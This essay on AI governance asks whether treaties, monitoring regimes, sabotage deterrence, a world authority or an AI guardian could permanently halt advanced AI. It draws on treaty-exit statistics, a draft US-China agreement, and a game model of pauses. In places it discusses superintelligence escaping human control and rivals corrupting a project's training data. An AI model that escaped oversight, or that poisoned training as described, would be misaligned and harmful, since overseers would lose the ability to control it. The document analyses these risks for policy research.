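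None of the three restraints has held everywhere. Some countries turned away from nuclear power, but others kept building reactors. British researchers deliberately infected 36 volunteers with the Covid virus in 2021, though to study the disease rather than to test a vaccine. An American start-up began releasing balloons of sulphur dioxide in 2022, in amounts far too small to affect the climate. AI Impacts is right to count these as temptations resisted, because a country can forgo most of a technology's benefits even if a few people somewhere are using it. But if a single user were enough to cause the harm that a restraint was meant to prevent, all three would count as failures.

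The incentive to use geoengineering may be weaker than its trillion-dollar value suggests. AI Impacts estimates that a large country would itself gain at least tens of billions of dollars a year, which is a small part of the world's total. No company could charge everyone else for a cooler planet, whereas a company that builds better AI can sell it.

### How often treaties and institutions end

Famous cases may mislead because people remember the dramatic ones, so it helps to count across many treaties. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. Withdrawals were rare, but more common than many legal scholars had supposed. From 1975 on, a state left a treaty every ten days on average.

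Of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945, only 191, or 3.5 per cent, had seen even one member withdraw. Many of the treaties were still young, however, and the share was 14 per cent among the 265 from 1945 to 1949. If the risk of a first withdrawal is constant, that share implies a risk of about 0.26 per cent a year. A treaty would then have a 77 per cent chance of keeping all its members for a century and a 7 per cent chance for a millennium.

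This rate is a rough guide at best. It may be too high, because some withdrawals are administrative, as when a state leaves an outdated labour convention to join its replacement. But it is more likely to be too low for a ban on AI, because many treaties require little that their members wouldn't do anyway, and Helfer's figures leave out secret breaches. Arms treaties can also lose members quickly when a neighbour becomes more dangerous. Five countries bordering Russia left the 1997 convention against landmines between December 2025 and February 2026.

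States could write a treaty with no way out, but they hardly ever do. In the sample used in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos 2016), 70 per cent of agreements allow withdrawal and 19 per cent let a state suspend some of its obligations. Only 13 agreements, about 6 per cent, contain neither provision and have no time limit. Helfer knows of no international instrument that expressly prohibits withdrawal (*Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, 2019). The notice that states must give before withdrawing is often short. Finke calculates that four months would be at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements analysed in *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau 2010).

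States have a good reason to include exit clauses in treaties. Helfer explains that an easy exit encourages more states to join and to accept deeper commitments, but it also tempts them to leave as soon as the treaty becomes inconvenient. If exit is difficult, states may refuse to sign, or may break the treaty if complying becomes more burdensome. Negotiators who want a permanent ban would therefore have to choose which of these risks to accept.

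Of the 561 international organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39 per cent) had ceased to exist by 2015, at an average age of 23. Security organisations appear to be at higher risk than others, and organisations with a worldwide membership at much lower risk than regional ones. Of the 24 founded before 1900, 11 were still operating in 2015, which corresponds to a closure risk of at most 0.7 per cent a year. In *What Kills International Organizations?*, the political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni identifies external shocks as a leading cause of closure. Closures clustered around the world wars, and another such war might be when the world most needs an organisation to monitor AI.

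Nearly half of the organisations that died merged with another or handed their work to a successor. A permanent block can be an unbroken series of obstacles, so such a death need not matter if the successor takes over before anyone exploits the gap. Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, find that 21 major organisations have died since 1815, a considerably lower rate than for minor ones.

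An organisation also does not usually collapse because a member leaves. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that fears of collapse are mostly unfounded, and that many dominant regional powers later return, often after reforms. Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in the 1950s and returned within a few years. An organisation enforcing a halt to AI might not be able to wait that long, because the country that left could spend those years building AI.

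*The Breakdown of International Treaties* (2025) argues that treaties that began with overwhelming consensus have tended to be fragile, while those that emerged from intense disagreement have been fairly sturdy. If this applies to AI, a ban that almost every government signed in the weeks after a frightening accident might not last once the fear faded.

### What fifty clean years can prove

Suppose a ban has held for *T* years without a failure, and its hazard λ is constant but unknown. The chance of such a record is e^(−λ*T*). To find a 95 per cent upper bound on the hazard, statisticians ask how large λ could be before so good a record became a surprise, meaning that it had only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

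e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / *T* ≈ 3/*T*.

If a ban has lasted fifty years without failing, the upper bound on its risk of failure is 6 per cent a year. A ban with a risk that high would have almost no chance of lasting another century.

| Years without a failure | Upper bound on the yearly hazard | Chance of another century at that hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% |
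| 1,000 | 0.3% | 74% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 99.9% |

The last row gives the track record we would need to show, from experience alone, that a ban had a 90 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years, but people have kept written records for only about 5,000 years. After nearly 30 years, the bound for human cloning is about 10 per cent a year.

The 6 per cent figure is an upper bound on a ban's annual risk of failure, and it gives no reason to think the actual risk is close to that. Fifty years without a failure are consistent with an annual risk of 0.1 per cent, and also with a ban that could never fail. A long record therefore can't rule out permanence, but it is weak evidence for it.

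The Biological Weapons Convention provides only 51 years of evidence about how long it will last without a withdrawal, even though it has 189 parties. If all of them had belonged from the beginning, they would have 9,639 years of membership between them, and the upper bound on each party's chance of leaving would be about 0.03 per cent a year. But any of the 189 could be the first to leave, so the bound for the whole convention is the sum of their bounds. That is 5.9 per cent a year, the same as for a single 51-year record.

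The result also depends on what counts as a failure. The convention has never failed if failure means withdrawal, but it failed at once if failure means that a party builds the forbidden weapons. For 17 years, an outsider who counted withdrawals would have seen no sign of that failure. The 3/*T* bound assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure. If a project violated a ban on AI but went unnoticed and fell short of an explosion, the ban would appear never to have failed.

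Combining several bans would give a tighter estimate if the bans were alike. Twenty independent bans that each held for fifty years would add up to a thousand years without a failure, which would put an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on the yearly chance of failure. But a ban on cloning and a ban on battleships are unlikely to have the same chance of failing. Collections of successful restraint also leave out failures by design, so the cases AI Impacts has gathered can show that restraint is possible, but not how often it works.

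### Is AI harder or easier to give up?

AI differs from these technologies in ways that could make restraint either harder or easier, and the most obvious difference is its value. Governments could give up germ weapons without losing much military power, and the United States did so in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. Advanced AI could bring both military power and profit. Finke assumes that governments negotiating a halt would expect unrestricted development to bring a substantial, lasting rise in economic growth. None of the successful cases combined rewards of this kind with so many actors who wanted them.

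Substitutes could reduce the pressure. Chemical companies accepted the end of CFCs more readily once they had replacements to sell. Finke expects that a halt to more capable AI would leave existing systems in use, and these could do much of what people want AI to do. But they would be a poor substitute for anyone who wants a decisive advantage over a rival, or a cure that present systems can't find.

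Whether a restraint lasts seems to depend heavily on how easily others can spot violations. A battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide, whereas the Soviet germ programme stayed officially secret until Yeltsin's admission. Training a leading AI model is closer to shipbuilding for now because it takes large data centres, but research on algorithms could be done in an ordinary office. The speed of detection matters too. Scientists took about six years to discover and report the rise in CFC-11, while Finke cites a case in which developers completed a leading AI data centre in about four months.

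Fear is the best reason to think AI might be easier to restrain. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would have led to nuclear war at one in three or more. Finke argues that such beliefs led states to accept international inspections they would otherwise have found too costly or intrusive. Fear of superintelligence could be stronger in one respect, because a country that believes superintelligence would escape human control has no reason to want its own, whereas countries that build nuclear weapons expect to be safer for having them. AI Impacts deliberately looked for cases of restraint based on harms to other people, and actors who fear for themselves should be easier to restrain than the actors in those cases.

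That fear would have to be nearly universal and last for generations, among people who had never seen the disaster they were avoiding. The five governments that withdrew from the landmine treaty knew what mines do to civilians, but they left because they had come to fear Russia more. A government that feared a rival's AI more than its own might make the same choice, however dangerous it believed superintelligence to be.

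## Could an agreement to halt AI development last indefinitely?

Governments could sign an open-ended agreement to halt AI development, but there is little reason to expect it to last indefinitely. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the most detailed draft of such an agreement, concede that theirs might fail before the danger has passed. In an economic model by Gan, policing a pause stops being worthwhile for two rival countries after about a year and a half. That estimate depends on assumed numbers and on a stock of chips that keeps growing. An agreement that stopped the growth or removed the chips could last much longer.

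Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement of unlimited duration, but they want it to hold only until people can develop superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades. A permanent block would require the same mechanisms to work forever.

### What each part of the draft guards against

Under the draft, the United States and China would form an executive council that could later admit others, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. Each main provision addresses a different way a halt could fail.

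| Provision | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| No training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and none above 10²² without approval | A member trains a dangerous system openly or by accident |
| No more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites | Someone trains a system in a small hidden cluster |
| An inventory of existing chips and tracking of new ones | A member hides chips or smugglers divert them |
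| Checks on what the chips are doing | A declared data centre secretly trains a forbidden system |
| Limits on research into algorithms and AI chips | Dangerous systems come to need so few chips that nobody can monitor them |
| Export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, force | A country outside the agreement goes ahead |
| A year's notice before leaving, and surrender of chips | A member leaves in order to race |
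| American and Chinese vetoes over changes | Members gradually weaken the rules |

Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and developers could use only methods on an approved list. A separate limit of 10²³ operations would apply to further training of older models. Governments can't recall the many powerful models that developers have already released for anyone to download, but they can try to limit how much people improve them.

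The vetoes let either the United States or China block looser rules, but they also let either country block tighter ones. If better algorithms made 10²⁴ operations dangerous, the head of the technical body could lower the limit at once, but the lower limit would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it.

The exit clause is stricter than those of most arms treaties. A departing country would have to hand over its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or let inspectors disable them. But a government leaving to build superintelligence has the most reason to keep its chips. Scher and colleagues found no ready precedent for the clause, and they acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest that the United States and China could each install switches in the other's data centres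 that would let it permanently disable the chips there.

### Finding the chips

The 16-chip limit is meant to make the training limits hard to evade. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach 10²² operations in a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ in 28 hours.

Large clusters are also the easiest to find, because they use as much power as a town and leave sales records. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with 10,000 chips, but are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The draft gives members 120 days to find and declare every cluster above the limit, but under its search timetable, authorities aren't expected to register the smallest until the second year.

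New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. The existing stock is harder to account for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. One per cent of the lower figure, or 1,000 chips, could reach the training limit in 12 days.

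If inspectors suspected a hidden site, a member could request an inspection. If the executive council approved the request by consensus, the host country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. But the consensus rule would let the United States or China block an inspection on its own territory. The draft therefore relies heavily on these two countries, the most able to build superintelligence, to monitor each other through spies, satellites and informants.

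### Checking what the chips are doing

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to check whether anyone is misusing chips, which counting them can't show. A data centre declares every job its chips have run, and inspectors check the declarations, for example by rerunning some of the jobs on computers that both sides trust. If the records account for almost all of the chips' time, too little is left for a forbidden training run.

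Inspectors would have to verify very nearly all of a site's work. A site with 10,000 H100s can reach 10²⁴ operations in 28 hours, about 0.3 per cent of a year, and a site with 100,000 would need only 0.03 per cent. If inspectors verified 99 per cent of the smaller site's work, the remaining time would be enough for three forbidden runs, provided the operators could combine the unverified hours.

Limiting the connections between chips may be more practical. Thousands of chips training a model exchange far more data than they do when answering questions with a finished one. Inspectors could allow fast links within small groups of chips but only slow links to everything else. The groups could then run existing models but not train large new ones together. Scher and Thiergart consider this promising because it needs only minor changes to existing equipment. But it depends on training methods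 not changing. If developers learn to train across many small sites with slow connections, inspectors will have to watch those sites too.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that verification is probably feasible given strong political will, even at short notice, because on-site inspectors can replace technology that does not exist yet. Most of the technical methods need years of development. A year after their report, Scher and colleagues had seen no significant progress on chips that could report their own use securely, and still expected good versions to take two to five years.

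### The research ban

Without a ban on research, better algorithms would soon make the chip limit too high. If algorithms improved threefold a year, governments would have to cut the limit from 16 chips to one within two and a half years to keep the same margin of safety, and after that they would have to monitor ordinary computers. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, which is roughly two years of progress at that rate.

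The draft would therefore restrict research that makes general AI systems more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on training across scattered sites. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Members would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and offer asylum to whistleblowers. The small number of people involved would make this easier, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff.

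*Why a research ban?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, guesses that outlawing the publication of new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 per cent of people, and says the police would deal with the rest. At that rate, five of the 5,000 would carry on, or 70 of the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences. Without salaries, colleagues or large computers, most of them would probably achieve little. But research on algorithms needs no factory or shipment that a satellite could see, and the police would have to find the equivalent of these five or 70 people in every generation.

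### Why the drafters doubt that it would last

Scher and colleagues admit that making the agreement last for as long as the world needs it "may not be practical". They name two main threats, countries that stay outside the agreement and secret projects run by member states, and say it is hard to predict how well their measures would prevent either. They add that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A halt could therefore collapse if enough governments came to believe, even wrongly, that someone had cheated.

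New ways of building AI could also undermine the agreement. Its limits depend on progress requiring huge training runs on specialised chips. A different approach, perhaps one closer to how the brain works, might need far less computation, and Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would not be robust if such an approach succeeded. They also saw early signs of change within the current approach, since some models now give better answers when they compute for longer, which a limit on training would not restrict.

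The draft also assumes that existing AI systems can't contribute much to creating superintelligence, so it lets people keep using them. Scher and colleagues thought this assumption was true in August 2025. It was less clearly true by October 2026, when OpenAI's agents could complete many of the company's shorter research tasks alone. If such systems can find better algorithms, a halt has to control how people use them as well as how people train new ones. Scher and colleagues warn that this would require more invasive measures and that verification might become impossible.

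### Gan's model of a pause

Even if inspectors can detect cheating, governments must be willing to pay for the inspections. Gan asks when two rivals would keep a pause voluntarily. In his example, the follower is six months behind the leader, and both propose to pause for 36 months while continuing safety research. Each can keep the agreement or secretly break it.

Gan gives each country a payoff in arbitrary units. Surviving is worth 1, and controlling the future is worth another 4, which the two countries share equally unless one breaks the pause and the other does not respond. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one develops AI and 40 per cent if both do. Pausing subtracts 0.2 from a country's payoff, and developing AI subtracts 0.8.

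| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A country breaks out and the other doesn't respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| A country waits while the other breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both countries prefer a joint pause to a race, but without monitoring, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the other pauses, a country's payoff is 3.2 if it races and 2.5 if it pauses. If the other races, the payoffs are 1.0 and 0.6. So both race, and each gets 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it would get from a joint pause.

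Monitoring can change this. Suppose inspectors would discover a secret project at an average rate of *m* times a month, and that the other country has a response window of *w* months before the breakout becomes decisive. The chance that the project stays hidden throughout the window is e^(−*mw*). If it does, the cheating country gets 3.2. If inspectors find it in time, the other country restarts its own programme, since racing brings 1.0 and waiting only 0.6, and the cheat gets 1.0. Keeping to the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

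2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)).

Subtracting 1.0 from both sides gives 1.5 ≥ 2.2 × e^(−*mw*), and taking logarithms gives

*m* ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5) / *w* ≈ 0.383 / *w*.

A shorter window requires more monitoring to deter a breakout. With a window of 12 months, *m* must be at least 0.032, or one discovery every 31 months on average.

Each country must also gain more from a joint pause than it loses to monitoring. In Gan's model, a joint pause is worth 1.5 more than a race and monitoring subtracts 27 × *m*, so neither country will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

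### How the response window shrinks

For the follower's breakout, the window is the time it would need to catch up with the paused leader, which is 12 months at the start of the pause. Neither country's AI improves during the pause, so the capability gap stays the same. But Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a follower that breaks out later has more chips and can close that gap faster.

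| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, the payoff from pausing falls to 1.0, the same as the payoff from racing. Inspectors could still deter a breakout after that, but both countries would rather race than pay them. By comparison, the AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040.

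Gan finds two ways to make the agreement last longer. If both countries commit to the same amount of safety research and let inspectors verify it, the pause becomes safer and therefore more valuable. In the example, this cuts the risk of catastrophe under a pause from 10 to 6.8 per cent, and cooperation remains worthwhile until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring, without the matched safety research, keeps cooperation worthwhile through month 31.8. Cooperation has not broken down by then, but the game no longer applies because so little of the 36-month pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could catch up.

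Slower restarts and more expensive monitoring have the opposite effect. If the leader needs a month to restart after discovering a breakout, the last date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8, or to month 10.9 if it needs two months. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement.

Monitoring can also deter a breakout without reliably stopping one. At the start of the pause, the level of monitoring that makes cheating unattractive would have only a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time. The most monitoring that either country would pay for raises this to 49 per cent. That is enough to deter a government that weighs its options as the model assumes. But a government that misjudged them and tried anyway would still have about an even chance of success, so a single misjudgement could end a pause meant to be permanent.

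### How far to trust the dates

Gan does not offer 18.9 months as a forecast. He says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and the other payoffs and the cost of monitoring are also illustrative. The dates are sensitive to these assumptions. For example, if the leader would win 55 per cent of the control in a race instead of half, the follower has less to gain from the pause, and the last date falls to month 10.8.

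In the model, a breakout also succeeds as soon as the follower overtakes the paused leader. This assumption makes sense if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because it allows a crippling cyberattack. It makes less sense if the goal is to be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but then slows down because it has nobody left to copy. The leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, at month 39.6. If only finishing first mattered, a breakout would achieve little, and the follower's shrinking window for one would be no reason to end the pause.

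Other changes shorten the agreement. A follower with as many chips as the leader, but still six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months. That is less than the 6.89 months the example requires, so the two would never agree to pause unless monitoring became cheaper. If they were also equally capable, and a breakout became decisive after a year of full-speed progress, cooperation could last until month 12.4.

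The outcome also depends on how dangerous the governments believe AI to be, and more fear does not always help. Gan replaces the assumed risks with those from his simulation of AI development, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. At first, the leader would rather let a cheating rival win than join such a race, so its threat to restart development deters nobody. Safety research makes a race less deadly over time, so an agreement becomes possible at month 6.1, but it lasts only until month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28 per cent risk, the threat is believable from the start, but the pause is worth so little that cooperation ends almost immediately.

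The model covers one round of decisions at a time and leaves out renegotiation. A longer relationship between the two countries could make cooperation easier than in the model, while false alarms could make it harder. Even when the conditions for cooperation hold, the countries could still race, because a country that expects the other to cheat does best by cheating too.

### Stopping the growth of chips, or removing them

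The response window shrinks in Gan's model because the stock of chips keeps growing. Governments that can count and monitor chips could also limit how many are made. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the executive council cap yearly production at a level that allows members to replace old chips and expand modestly, but not to stockpile enough for a quick breakout.

By month 18.9 of Gan's example, computing power has grown about ninefold. If it grew by 5 per cent a year instead of doubling every six months, ninefold growth would take about 45 years. With everything else unchanged, cooperation would remain worthwhile for at least that long. If computing power didn't grow at all, the window would not shrink and, under the model, the agreement would not have to end by any particular date.

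A cap on chips works only if the research ban holds as well. At the historical rate of a threefold improvement a year, two years of better algorithms would have much the same effect as nine times as many chips. With a cap on chips alone, the agreement could therefore last little longer than in Gan's original example.

Scher and colleagues also consider having members decommission existing AI chips and the supply chain that makes them. A country that wanted to break out might then need a decade or more to build what it required, which would give others much longer to intervene. With a window of 120 months, Gan's formula implies that one discovery every 26 years on average would be enough to deter a breakout. If the countries instead bought the most monitoring they were willing to pay for in his example, they would have a 99.9 per cent chance of catching a secret project in time, compared with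 49 per cent at the start of the original pause.

If some government tried to break out once every decade, and each attempt had about a 0.13 per cent chance of escaping detection, the agreement would have a 99 per cent chance of surviving a century and a 28 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 years. These figures roughly extend Gan's model of a three-year pause and assume that monitoring stays equally good throughout. They still suggest that the length of a breakout matters more than the number of inspectors.

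Scher and colleagues decided against dismantling chips because they think governments can track them well enough, and because dismantling them would cause the world to lose everything useful that AI does today. That loss would make an agreement less attractive, though in Gan's example the gain from cooperating could fall from 1.5 to about 0.4 before a country with a ten-year window preferred to race. A more serious problem is that the decade applies to a country that starts with nothing. A government that hid some of its chips before the dismantling would need much less time, and would face rivals that had given up theirs. The time needed would also fall if someone found a way to build superintelligence with fewer chips or ordinary ones.

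### Diplomacy between the United States and China

American and Chinese government teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that President Trump and President Xi agreed later that month to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November.

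In November, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described the aims of the US-China dialogue on AI. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as saying that the countries expect to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". They are also setting up a direct channel to warn each other about serious incidents. According to UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*, he wanted to advance the dialogue when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a regional summit scheduled for 18 and 19 November. He added that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences.

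None of these aims would limit what either country may build. They resemble the early steps of a plan by Scher and colleagues for how governments might work up to a halt. In that plan, the United States and China first make joint declarations and open secure lines of communication. They then disclose where their data centres are and give notice of large training runs, and only then negotiate a ban. The aims Bessent described include a line of communication, but not disclosure of data centres or notice of training runs.

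## Could force, a world authority or an AI guardian make the block permanent?

Force alone is unlikely to block an intelligence explosion permanently, because countries can sabotage only the AI projects they know about. A world authority could monitor projects more closely, but every later generation of its leaders would have to support the ban. An AI guardian is the best candidate for a lasting block because it might never age or change its goals. But a guardian able to enforce the ban may have to be the kind of system the ban was meant to prevent.

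Force, a world authority and an AI guardian have an advantage over a treaty because they don't need the continued consent of everyone they restrain. In Gan's model, a treaty lasts only while both governments find it worthwhile.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the great powers can already restrain one another without a treaty. A country that built superintelligence could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the system, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Its rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project when it comes close to succeeding, and a government that expects sabotage has little reason to start. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war. It presents MAIM as a description of the situation rather than a call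 for attacks.

The sabotage would escalate in steps. A rival would begin by spying on the developers' messages and phones. It might then use hackers or insiders to corrupt the training data, so that the finished system performs poorly. Training runs often go wrong anyway, so the developers might not suspect sabotage. If this failed, the rival could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

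A country could try to protect its data centre by burying it. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars. The site would also be hard to cool and expand, insiders could still betray it, and rivals would have years to sabotage the construction.

Under a treaty, each additional country is one more that might break out, but under deterrence it is also one more that might stop a breakout. If three rivals each have an independent 70 per cent chance of finding and disabling a project, the probability that it escapes all of them is 0.3³, or about 3 per cent. If each rival's chance drops to 20 per cent, that probability rises to 0.8³, or about 51 per cent.

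### Smaller projects are harder to sabotage

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) names two conditions for stable deterrence: each side must be able to see enough of what the other is doing, and to sabotage it. The paper adds that governments can improve both abilities. They may have to do so quickly, because better algorithms could reduce the number of chips needed to build superintelligence. If a project needed 100,000 chips today and that number fell by two-thirds each year, it would need 10,000 after about two years and 100 after a little over six. Scher and colleagues expect hidden clusters to become quite difficult to find below 100 chips.

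Deterrence of this kind would not slow the improvement in algorithms. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to keep competing in ordinary AI and to build more chip factories at home, so chips and ideas would accumulate during the standoff. They suggest using AI inspectors, which could examine a site's code and report only whether the site was following the rules. They think such inspectors could still help once AI development needs fewer chips, but somebody would have to find the site first.

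Sabotage has a mixed record against nuclear programmes. The computer worm Stuxnet, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a model, destroyed an estimated 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and continued to enrich uranium. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein responded by starting a secret weapons programme, according to the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer. If governments reacted the same way to attacks on data centres, sabotage would speed up the move to small, hidden projects, which are the hardest to deter.

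*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also expects deterrence to be temporary, because hardware and algorithms will keep improving. It adds that the threat works only on leaders who already believe in it, and there may always be someone who doesn't. It also raises the possibility that deterrence would lead countries to train AI systems that strongly favour their own side and police their rivals, which might make the systems more inclined to seek power. Countries would probably train such systems anyway, so the additional danger is unclear. Deterrence raises the risk of war, but so does a race to build advanced AI. The paper doesn't reject deterrence outright, because a delay would leave more time to solve the technical problems.

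Hendrycks and colleagues write that the deterrence standoff "is not meant to persist for decades". They hope it will give way to a slow intelligence explosion under international supervision, with the benefits shared.

### A single authority

Rivals would have no reason to race if there were only one authority. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it controls the major features of its territory, such as taxation. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could even be a moral code, if everyone followed it and enforced it on everyone else. A world government on Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

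Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, because people have organised themselves into ever larger units, from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies. He also thinks a singleton could be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies allowed it to stop every internal challenge.

A singleton is stable partly by definition, because the term excludes anything that can't prevent threats to its own existence. It is harder to say whether a real government could gain that power and keep it. Bostrom mentions cryptography as one technology that could make centralised control more difficult.

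Even a singleton that lasted for ever might not block an intelligence explosion for ever, because it might later decide to allow one. Suppose a world republic has a 1 per cent chance in each 30-year generation of voting to lift its ban on advanced AI. The ban then has a 72 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years but only about a 3.5 per cent chance of lasting 10,000. To make the ban permanent, the founders would have to prevent later voters from lifting it, even for good reasons.

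### How totalitarian rule ends

A dictatorship would not have to face voters, but it would have to replace its dictator when he died. In *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter in a 2008 collection on global catastrophic risks, the economist Bryan Caplan examined what has ended totalitarian rule. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. The Soviet Union and China became less totalitarian after Stalin and Mao died and successors with different ideas took over. Caplan therefore regards succession as a major weakness of totalitarian rule.

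He thinks freer countries nearby are another, because their wealth shows people what they are missing and their armies force the regime to keep up. A totalitarian government has to choose between opening up, which weakens its control, and falling behind. If it ruled the whole world, it could stagnate safely because nobody would overtake it. Bostrom makes much the same point about a bad singleton. Emigration, ideas copied from neighbours or an invasion can correct a badly run country, but nothing outside a singleton could correct it.

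Caplan guesses that there is a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He puts the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of countries doesn't fall, and at 25 per cent if only one country remains. He calls this guesswork, and a few twentieth-century regimes provide little evidence. But even Caplan, who is very worried about a single world government, thinks it would probably not produce a thousand years of totalitarian rule.

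Such a regime would not necessarily block an intelligence explosion either. Its rulers might ban advanced AI because they feared losing control of it, or they might want it to watch their subjects or extend their own lives. Caplan worries that life extension would solve the problem of succession, and a dictator might see superintelligence as the fastest way to live longer.

### What total surveillance would cost

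Bostrom (2019), in *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, considers what governments would have to do if a technology made it easy for almost anyone to devastate civilisation. His examples include biological tools that let a person with basic training kill millions. He argues that at some level of technology, devastation becomes almost certain unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, police can't reliably prevent crimes, governments can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that almost any act will appeal to somebody.

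One of his illustrations is a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone wears around the neck. A computer interprets the recordings in real time. If it detects something suspicious, a human officer looks at the feed and can question the wearer or send police.

*Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*, an account of Bostrom's paper posted to the Extropians' mailing list, reports his estimate that the whole surveillance system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output, at $140 a tag. In Bostrom's paper, the $140 is the cost of monitoring one person for a year. Monitoring the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, which was about 0.8 per cent of world output after adjusting for price differences between countries, and 1.2 per cent at market exchange rates. The world spends roughly twice as much on its armed forces,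 so the cost would not rule out such a system.

False alarms might be a bigger problem. Suppose that 800 people in a world of 8 billion are secretly building forbidden AI, and that each year the system detects 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would find 792 of the builders and flag 8 million innocent people, about 10,000 for every builder found. It would also miss eight builders. If they escaped by luck, the system would probably catch them the following year, but if they had found a way to fool it, they could keep working and teach others to do the same.

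*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This is a fair reply to worries about home-made plagues, but it is less reassuring about AI, because people may build superintelligence to make money or cure diseases. The essay also questions whether technological development must continue. If all of it stopped, the authority would have fewer new threats to guard against, but the people it governed would give up far more than AI.

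In a passage quoted in the discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Bostrom writes that protection against many kinds of catastrophe is a considerable reason for surveillance and global governance. He says this reason is about as strong as the hypothesis is probable, then discusses the drawbacks. He does not conclude that anyone should introduce the tags.

### Whether a long pause needs a police state

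In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would impose open-ended legal restrictions that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years. But he argued that keeping a pause going for more than a few decades would plausibly require a "global police state".

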